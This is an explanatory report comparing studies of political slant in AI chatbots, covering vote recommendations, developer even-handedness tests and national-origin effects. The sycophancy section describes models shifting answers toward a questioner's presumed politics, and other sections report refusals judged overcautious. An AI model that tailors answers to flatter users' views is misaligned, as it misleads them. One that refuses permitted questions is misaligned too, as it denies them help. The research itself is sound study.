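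OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Google said it couldn't replicate the few one-sided answers the *Post* had obtained from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually leaves more room for context.

Anthropic's objection is serious because the *Post* limited every answer to 30 words. Few users ask for answers that short, and two sides of an argument about health insurance are hard to present in that space. The *Post* also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. A critic reran the questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got results similar to the *Post*'s with the same instructions, and then removed the instructions in stages. Finally, the critic dropped questions where the position attributed to one party has little support even within that party, such as whether the United States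 should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, which few Republicans favor.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s own test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic used AI models to score the answers, but their scores matched the *Post*'s own labels in 178 of 180 cases. The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to what ChatGPT users read, though GPT-5.5 may still have a slant. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, and when the critic rescored the answers to account for this, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. Only about one in ten of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left positions,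 and most of the rest were moderate. When it has room for a longer answer, GPT-5.5 seems to include the other side's arguments without giving them equal weight.

Forced short answers can reveal a tendency in the model, even though they exaggerate how much of it reaches users. A model with no tilt and too little space for both sides should drop the right's arguments about as often as the left's. GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right's. Some of the questions, including the conquest question, made this more likely, but they can hardly account for such a lopsided ratio.

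The critique also affects the 2025 survey, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same questions and nearly the same instructions as the *Post*, with a longer word limit. In the critic's rerun, removing every instruction except the word limit cut GPT-5.5's share of purely left-leaning answers from 62 to 34 percent. The word "essay" may have been partly responsible, since an essay often argues for one side, though the evidence for this is within the margin of error. The 2025 respondents rated older models, for which the effect may have been smaller, but they may well have seen more slant than they would have in answers to the bare questions.

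### Asking a model whom to vote for

The research group Convovo went further than the *Post* by telling models to name one candidate without hedging. On October 21, 2026, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in American elections and let them search the web. The main sample covered 479 races, and the researchers asked each model about every race three times, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Convovo's published data.

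| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refused to choose | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those choices going to the model's favored party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |

Readers could hardly disagree that a recommendation to vote for a named Democrat favors the Democratic Party. In the Beirut experiment, partisans judged the same coverage differently. Here, the models were asked the same questions and no reader's judgment was involved, so the differences in their answers have to come from the models or from the web pages each one found.

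However, the choices depended heavily on the setup. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear which one caused the refusals. The main test also used the developer interface to the models. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok chat apps, both declined to answer. Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to get such recommendations, at least by asking outright.

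Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025, it gave a mixture of answers in June 2026, and in October it mostly recommended Republicans. These results don't establish that Grok moved from the left to the right, because they come from different versions doing different tasks. A model could argue against the death penalty in a short essay and still recommend Republican candidates after searching the web. To show that the model had changed, someone would have to give the same task to successive versions.

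### Models that adjust to the person asking

All these tests treat slant as a fixed property of the model. But models are prone to sycophancy, meaning that they tend to adapt their answers to a user's apparent views. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested how much this affects measurements of political slant.

The researchers used three sets of multiple-choice questions: the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz) and two collections from the polling organization Pew. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and they produced 30,990 responses. When the models had no information about who was asking, every one leaned left on all three sets. The researchers then added a single sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the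 following question," and left the question unchanged.

For the Pew survey questions, they could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The table shows the results for the 500 questions that most divided the two parties. Each range runs from the lowest model to the highest.

| Stated identity of the person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
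|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure with no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence moved the six models by 28 to 62 percentage points, enough to put them all closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most of these questions. By the researchers' main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. One reason is that they were already so close to the Democrats that they had little room to move closer.

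Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models adapt to a presumed questioner even when no identity is stated. In a follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time, not far below the 87 percent for a self-described progressive. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of responses, often citing the multiple-choice format. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a model that seems to lean left in a test is partly tailoring its answers to what a presumed academic would like.

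The evidence for that last step is weaker than the paper's title implies. A model that treats the Democratic option as the best answer might also name it when asked what someone else wants to hear. The researchers also tried describing the questioner as an ordinary American, a retiree filling in a survey or a student doing homework. The student description made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers to the right by about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the left lean came mainly from assuming that an academic was asking, it should have shrunk much more when a retiree asked. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge they haven't shown that the lean would disappear with a neutral questioner.

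The models may also have taken "as a conservative Republican" to be an instruction to answer in a conservative way. The researchers accept that this probably contributed but doubt it was the only cause. Whatever the cause, a Republican who mentions their politics may get very different answers from those that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed to their respondents, which were answers to questions that gave no information about the person asking.

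### When two partisans are reading different answers

People don't usually mention their party before asking a question, but ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a test that Princeton researchers ran in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections to see how memory affects political answers.

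The participants were 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The same questions were sent from each participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The models weren't told which answers had drawn on ChatGPT's memory.

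The researchers had to ask four times because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. This let them subtract the ordinary variation from the difference between answers with and without memory, which left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

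The average effect is small, far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. A chatbot's memory may contain little about a user's politics, and a long answer about tariffs can change its emphasis without changing its position, whereas a multiple-choice answer can't. The Princeton researchers also couldn't remove all personal information by turning memory off, because a model can often still access a user's name and approximate location, so their comparison may miss some of the personalization.

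Answers with and without memory sometimes differed by much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to support for the Senate. The raters gave the answer without memory a 0. They gave the answer with memory a −3 because it recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

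AI models produced these ratings, and *AI's Political Architecture* reports that such ratings often differ from how Americans perceive the same answers. The Princeton figures are also preliminary. It is unclear whether readers would notice an average shift of a tenth of a point, though they would presumably notice that one answer told them how to vote and another didn't.

Two people who argue about whether ChatGPT is biased may therefore have received answers with different slants. They should complain less about bias against their side, because each person's answer has moved slightly toward their own views. If both still say the chatbot favors their opponents, they would probably disagree even more sharply if they read the same text. So a survey that asks people about the chatbot they use at home could underestimate how much their politics affects their judgment.

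The difference can be larger when people use different chatbots. A Republican who complains that ChatGPT favors Democrats and a Democrat who complains that Grok favors Republicans could both be right. The difference between the chatbots would then explain their disagreement about AI, without any appeal to psychology. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided these problems by having both parties rate answers from the same set. This required using answers that respondents hadn't asked for, from models that had no information about the respondents.

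## The view that there is no neutral standard to perceive

Researchers can trace perceived slant to the reader or to the model's answers, but neither finding tells them what an unslanted answer would look like. Some scholars think that contested political questions have no such answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call an answer biased is to compare it with a standard for what an unbiased answer would be.
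2. People use several such standards, and these give conflicting results for the same answer.
3. Nothing outside politics determines which standard is right.
4. Therefore, some disputes about bias are really disputes about the standard, and people can have them even when they agree about everything an answer contains.

Psychologists had already found that partisans hold news coverage to different standards. That finding leaves open whether one side's standard is wrong, and according to this argument, there may be no wrong standard.

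### Why neutrality might be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why no model can achieve it. A model that treats every viewpoint politely is acting on tolerance and civility, which are political values. A moderate position between left and right is still a position. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects on readers are too uncertain to measure and its developers' intentions are hidden.

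They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. Training data and human raters have biases, and because a model's answers vary, it can be neutral on average and still sometimes give a biased answer.

The technical obstacles don't support the third premise, because biased data can pull a model off center only if there is a center. The difficulty of confirming neutrality doesn't support it either, since it can be hard to check whether a model meets even a clear standard. The points about tolerance, moderation and silence are more relevant, but Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values, such as tolerance. Most people who ask a chatbot about gun laws probably accept those values.

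Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's requests is itself biased |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused, or take a stated fact as an endorsement |
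| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone alike and treats similar topics alike | Users lose personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | Users hear less from the other side |
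| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse people, and some models may spread misinformation |

Some standards of neutrality contradict each other. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory feature moved answers slightly toward each user's own party, which is a small failure under uniform neutrality but a small success under reflective neutrality.

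Fisher and colleagues also decided how models should answer each type of question, then tested several models. They wanted several viewpoints in answers to political opinion questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o presented them 99.3 percent of the time. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6 percent of those directly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time, which the researchers considered overcautious. But the declaration includes a right to housing, and someone who thinks that right is debatable would prefer Claude's approach. The researchers acknowledge that their choices were subjective.

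### Two questions and five standards

Two hypothetical answers from the same chatbot show where common standards conflict. When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, the chatbot gives equally long arguments for both sides and no verdict. When asked whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, it says yes and explains the evidence.

| Standard | Death penalty: both sides, no verdict | Warming: "yes," with evidence |
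|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | Unbiased | Biased |
| Midpoint of public opinion | Unbiased if the public is evenly split | Biased if many people disagree |
| Expert consensus | Applies only to the factual parts | Unbiased |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Depends on how the model answers the other side | Depends on how the model answers the other side |
| Refusal to take sides | Unbiased | Biased |

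The standards mostly lead to the same judgment of the death penalty answer, which is surprising for a question about values. Disagreements appear when someone tries to apply them. To give each side equal space, a developer needs a list of sides, and a list of only "keep it" and "abolish it" leaves out people who would keep the death penalty only for terrorism.

The midpoint of public opinion depends on which public the developer has in mind. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Sweden abolished the death penalty long ago, so an answer at the midpoint of American opinion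 on the death penalty would probably be far from the midpoint of Swedish opinion.

Even an answer that meets most of the standards can favor one side in practice. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that neutrality inherently prioritizes the status quo and may suppress new ideas. If a chatbot tells everyone in a state with the death penalty that there are good arguments on both sides, it gives them little reason to change the law, while the same answer helps abolitionists in a state that has no death penalty. Hall told Harrison that there is "no clean solution" and that companies should decide which values they consider non-negotiable. The objection seems stronger against refusals than against balanced answers, since a balanced answer at least exposes readers to the reformers' best arguments.

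The standards conflict on global warming, where equal space would require the chatbot to present a well-supported finding and its denial as equally credible. The Fairness Doctrine imposed a similar obligation on American broadcasters from 1949 until the government repealed it in 1987. It required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall reports that critics thought it led networks to avoid contentious issues altogether.

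Refusing to take sides can also produce absurd answers. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed this. Hall thinks models should lay out the tradeoffs when a question depends on values, but say so when the evidence is overwhelming.

The third premise is therefore weak for questions like the one about warming. Evidence from outside politics supports one answer, and a standard that counts that answer as biased does not measure what most people want from a chatbot. A partisan who distrusts climate scientists may object to deferring to them, but evidence can help resolve that dispute about who is reliable. The premise is much stronger for questions about the death penalty. Many questions mix facts and values, and people also disagree about which questions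 are settled.

Equal treatment of mirrored requests can mean giving the same answer or giving equally good help. If one person believes that humans are causing global warming and another doubts it, a model that tells both of them "yes, humans are causing it" meets the first standard. To meet the second, it would have to write an equally persuasive essay for each, and an honest model could hardly do that for the doubter without inventing evidence.

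Mirrored requests can also reveal bias in refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analyze legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs. The rate for the other models was at most 2.8 percent. Someone who saw only the rejection might think the model was being careful to stay out of the dispute.

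Other people don't want a model to stay out of disputes. In *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, Ruiz (2026) criticized Claude for not answering definitively when asked to compare two political tactics. One was a Democrat endorsing a Republican, and the other was Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator.

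Researchers continue to propose new standards. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, suggest that a fair model should give equal probability to text from every political group. Across ten models and 37 languages, they found that models assigned lower probability to text from far-right and nationalist parties than to text from social-democratic ones. Their standard treats small and large parties equally, whereas the midpoint of public opinion depends on how many people hold each view.

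### How developers turn neutrality into a test

Companies that want to measure bias have to choose a standard. Anthropic chose mirrored requests, a method described in its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A second model then grades the pair of answers on even-handedness (similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence), how often they acknowledge opposing views, and how often the first model refuses.

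Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Four of the six models had these results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Which model looks best depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97 percent, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, and Grok almost never refused.

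The test depends on other choices too. Anthropic weighted all topics equally, concentrated on American politics and graded only single answers to short prompts. It tested Claude with its standing instructions, which tell the model to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can appreciably affect the results, so this may have helped Claude, although Gemini still came first. Answers also score higher on even-handedness when they give similarly strong evidence for both sides, which could conflict with Anthropic's separate goal of accuracy when the evidence strongly favors one side.

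When Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, GPT-5 and the original grader agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Both graders had the same written instructions, yet GPT-5 was evidently more willing to accept a neutral tone in place of equal help. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

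Claude's scores have since risen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scores of 99 percent in October 2026. The site, which is machine-run, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for those scores. In its own test, a judge model from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect result on so few pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so a high score partly reflects how well Claude meets the standard Anthropic chose.

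OpenAI grades each answer separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

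The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, and even these didn't score zero.

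OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most responses aren't about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT responses is political, as many as 0.17 percent of those could show signs of bias, which is still low.

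The two companies' tests can miss different things. Suppose a model writes strong essays for Democrats who request them and weak ones for Republicans. Anthropic's grader would receive both essays and should detect the difference. OpenAI's grader would receive each essay alone and wouldn't count it as one-sided coverage, because the user had asked for one side.

Hall objects to both tests on the grounds that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A slanted model may not detect its own slant, and the public is unlikely to trust a company's ratings of its own model. Using another company's model as the grader only partly helps, because the two models may share a slant.

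### What survives the argument

Some answers are slanted by every standard that applies to them. If a model writes a detailed defense of one party's tax plan but only three bullet points for the other's, it gives the parties unequal space and treats mirrored requests differently, and neither expert consensus nor the balance of public opinion would justify the difference. Such cases are consistent with the argument that neutrality is impossible, which implies only that *some* disputes are about which standard to use. The impossibility of neutrality is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a complaint about bias.

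People can also agree on a standard for a particular purpose. A debate coach should help both teams equally well, and a medical chatbot should follow expert consensus even if half its users dislike the result. Hall wants developers to base a model's default worldview on what the American public perceives as unslanted, because the purpose is public trust. Survey respondents did prefer answers from models told to be neutral. Agreeing on a standard is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which the same person may use as both a debate coach and a reference book. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing an approximation of neutrality according to the type of question, but someone still has to classify the questions.

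A third reply is that people who disagree about where the middle is can still agree that one answer is further left than another. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, provide some evidence for this. They adapted Anthropic's method to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, and had three judge models from different developers grade the same pairs. The judges' overall ratings ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent even-handed, but they agreed on which topics had the most lopsided answers (gender, immigration and climate change) and which side those answers favored.

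The same researchers also had each model write passages for, against and neutrally about each topic, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the request accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A model told to be neutral therefore does not write from one fixed position. The translated wording, rather than the language itself, might be the cause. Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88 percent of the total variation. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) similarly found that the phrasing of instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where models landed on the Political Compass Test.

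Comparisons therefore need a fixed set of prompts and a single standard. Two people may rank the same models differently if one measures equal help and the other measures acknowledgment of opposing views, as Anthropic's results for Grok and Opus illustrate.

### Showing competing accounts

If people cannot agree on a standard, a model could show how each side understands a disputed event. Asmolov (2026) proposes this in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* as an alternative to AI fact-checkers that label claims true or false. The proposal is partly a response to governments' use of fact-checking as propaganda. Russia, for example, sponsors its own international fact-checking network. Asmolov argues that in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, each side has its own fact-checkers, whose verdicts help people dismiss what the other side says.

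Under this proposal, an answer about a disputed airstrike might separate what investigators have verified, how each side interprets it, and what each interpretation assumes. The interface could also simulate a debate between recognizable viewpoints. Asmolov's partial precedent is X's Community Notes, which takes into account whether people with different perspectives rate a note as helpful. But Asmolov is wary of sorting every account into left, center and right, because fixed categories may reinforce the divisions they describe.

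Asmolov denies that this is relativism, because competing interpretations can coexist without being equally valid and the answer would still distinguish verified facts from falsehoods. This makes the proposal more defensible than giving every claim equal space, but it requires someone to decide what counts as verified. A government that controls a model could label its own claims as verified facts and its critics' claims as interpretations. Asmolov thinks the approach would be less open to such abuse than true-or-false verdicts, but acknowledges that it is largely untested and that separating legitimate disagreement from bad-faith falsehoods is a key difficulty.

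## Whether the developer's country changes how a model is judged

People may judge a chatbot by the country its developer is based in, because that is easy to learn, while few can find out how much influence a government has over the company. Americans worry about such influence mostly with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, while people in China may worry about it with ChatGPT.

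A country label can suggest several things about a model. Its answers may be slanted toward its home government's positions. It may also censor, by refusing certain questions or leaving out facts the government doesn't want people to discuss. The government may also be able to read what users type. Someone who says they don't trust Chinese AI could mean any of these, and a question about overall trust can't distinguish between them.

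### One model, two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran the cleanest test of the country label in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026, they had 403 American adults, from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, debate with a chatbot presented as newly released. Some participants read that it was "DiscoveryAI," from an American company, and the others that it was "ZhengheAI," from a Chinese one. All of them actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

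Participants first rated their agreement with the statement that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or the statement that social media makes people stupid. They read the description of the chatbot and rated how much they trusted it. They then had a three-round debate with the chatbot (GPT-4o), which was instructed to argue against their position. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and rated how objective the chatbot had been, for example whether it was "unbiased." This objectivity rating is the experiment's closest measure of perceived slant.

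| Measure | When | Effect of the Chinese label |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like trust (good intentions and integrity) | Before the debate | Lower by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Functionality trust (competence) | Before the debate | None; equivalence test passed |
| Perceived objectivity | After the debate | No reliable difference; equivalence test narrowly missed |
| Change in agreement | Before to after | No reliable difference; equivalence test passed |

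The chatbot persuaded participants under both names. The average participant moved from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, where higher scores are closer to the chatbot's position.

The equivalence tests matter because a study can miss a difference just by being too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.28 standard deviations. The data ruled out a difference that large for persuasion (*p* = .037) but not quite for perceived objectivity (*p* = .063). The published statistics imply that the objectivity ratings under the two labels differed by about 0.12 standard deviations, with a 90 percent interval reaching 0.29. A large effect on perceived bias is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. For comparison, Krismer's meta-analysis found an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations between opposing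 partisans who judged the same text.

The timing of the questions may also have hidden an effect. Participants rated objectivity only after the chatbot had contradicted them for three rounds, and by then its arguments may have mattered more to them than its nationality. They rated trust only before the debate, so it is unclear whether their lower trust in the Chinese chatbot lasted.

The transcripts contain little sign of resistance to the Chinese chatbot. GPT-5.5 scored all 1,209 participant messages without access to the label each participant had seen. Participants conceded points about equally often under both labels. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six under the Chinese label and four under the American one. The results for counterarguments and anger were inconclusive.

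The researchers had expected the label to have a stronger effect on people high in collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's own group combined with sensitivity to criticism of it. These participants did change their minds less, but they did so regardless of the label. Equivalence tests ruled out all but a small interaction between narcissism and the label, for both persuasion and perceived objectivity. People who are defensive about their country seem harder to persuade in general, even when the persuader is supposedly American.

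Among participants who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those who considered it competent moved further toward its position, but those who credited it with good intentions unexpectedly moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who think a foreign model is sincere may also think it is sincerely loyal to its own country. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. They found the pattern in only one of four groups, after their planned explanation had failed.

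The researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country. Judging from the number of messages, 222 people remained in the group shown the Chinese label and 181 in the group shown the American one. Random assignment alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in twenty, so people may have found the Chinese label easier to remember. If so, the exclusions removed more inattentive people from the American group, and the two groups were not perfectly comparable.

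The choice of topics is a more serious limitation. China gains little if an American changes their mind about whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers think the label could matter more when a chatbot is manipulative or argues for a position that benefits its home country, such as on Taiwan or trade. They also suspect that Americans feel less immediate hostility toward China than toward the other political party.

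*Hostile AI perception*, the chatbot version of the hostile media effect, may therefore be easier to find when the topic involves national rivalry. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) studies such a case in China, where chatbots correct geopolitically framed climate misinformation. The experiment varies whether the correction comes from a foreign or domestic AI and whether it discloses evidence, with a separate control condition. This design can test whether seeing the evidence makes people less suspicious of a foreign chatbot.

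### How users in China choose

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between February and April 2025, of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. They rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (emotional connection and support). They also rated their trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI.

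On average, they trusted DeepSeek slightly more on competence and clearly more on the emotional measure. The table shows how this depended on trust in government, comparing people one standard deviation below average with people one standard deviation above. All ratings are on a five-point scale.

| Type of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
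| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

The survey compares real products, which differ in much more than the developer's country. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and people in mainland China often need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT. These differences could explain why DeepSeek scored higher on average, but they less easily explain why its lead was larger among people who trust the government. That pattern suggests the developer's country affects trust through what people think of its government. But this is only a correlation, and people who trust the government may also use the two products for different things.

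Huang and colleagues argue that these users see the restrictions on Chinese models as protection rather than a defect. This is plausible, but the survey measured trust in the products and the government, not opinions about the restrictions.

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by trust. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* draws on 20 interviews in Shanghai in early 2025, in which 17 people strongly preferred Chinese tools, for quite different reasons. A teacher said that using the Chinese chatbot Doubao felt like supporting "our own team." An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she would know how to seek legal help there if something went wrong. A lawyer preferred ChatGPT on political subjects because, when he asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings, Chinese chatbots gave him stock answers, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms.

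One graduate student chose between DeepSeek and ChatGPT according to which government could cause her trouble over a particular conversation. She normally used DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she used ChatGPT to complain about her university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She could choose this way without believing that either chatbot's answers were more accurate.

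Twenty people in one city can't show how common such reasoning is. But their reasons include all three concerns, as well as national pride, which is unrelated to how a model behaves.

### How much answers differ by country

Researchers have found differences in what models from different countries write, but often not simple favoritism toward the developer's country. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). DeepSeek's model rated China and its leader Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi and gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

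DeepSeek also rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. OpenAI's model varied by language in a similar way, although it rated Xi much lower. The same model could therefore give Chinese-language and English-language users different impressions of China. These tests took place in March 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

One possible cause is the training text. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) reports that researchers found material from state-coordinated media often appears in training data and has more influence when people ask questions in that state's main language. This could affect a model from any country.

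Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, instead attribute geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when its developer teaches it how to answer users. They compared seven models before and after this stage by asking each to choose between countries in paired scenarios in English, French and Chinese. After post-training, models from six of the seven developers had shifted in favor of the developer's country or region. Mistral's model became pro-French only when the researchers asked in French.

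Other audits find that Chinese models still lean toward the United States in some respects. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used questionnaires about morality and values to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans, and asking in Chinese reduced this only slightly. In one test from *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), all four models, including Alibaba's Qwen, almost always ranked the United States higher than in an unbiased baseline and mostly ranked China lower.

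These results are compatible with those of Bladon and Bent, who measured how far post-training moved a model, whereas the other audits measured models' final positions. If a Chinese model is trained on largely Western text and starts out strongly pro-American, its developer can shift it toward China and still leave it leaning toward the United States. A model can also match American views on fairness while giving the Chinese government's account of Taiwan.

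Slant on particular topics is easier to see in full answers. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek 50 geopolitical questions in English through their websites. Both blamed Russia's actions for the war in Ukraine, but DeepSeek added a summary of China's official position. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said no, while DeepSeek described the government's concept of "whole-process people's democracy" and noted that most Western analysts consider China authoritarian. Readers may find DeepSeek's answer fairer if they want each side's account, but will probably prefer ChatGPT's if they want a model to follow expert consensus.

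The differences didn't always match the developers' countries. DeepSeek's answers were closer than ChatGPT's to the American position on whether the United States was forcing a trade war with China and whether the United Nations is an American puppet. Pacheco and colleagues concluded that the two models agreed more than their countries' positions would suggest.

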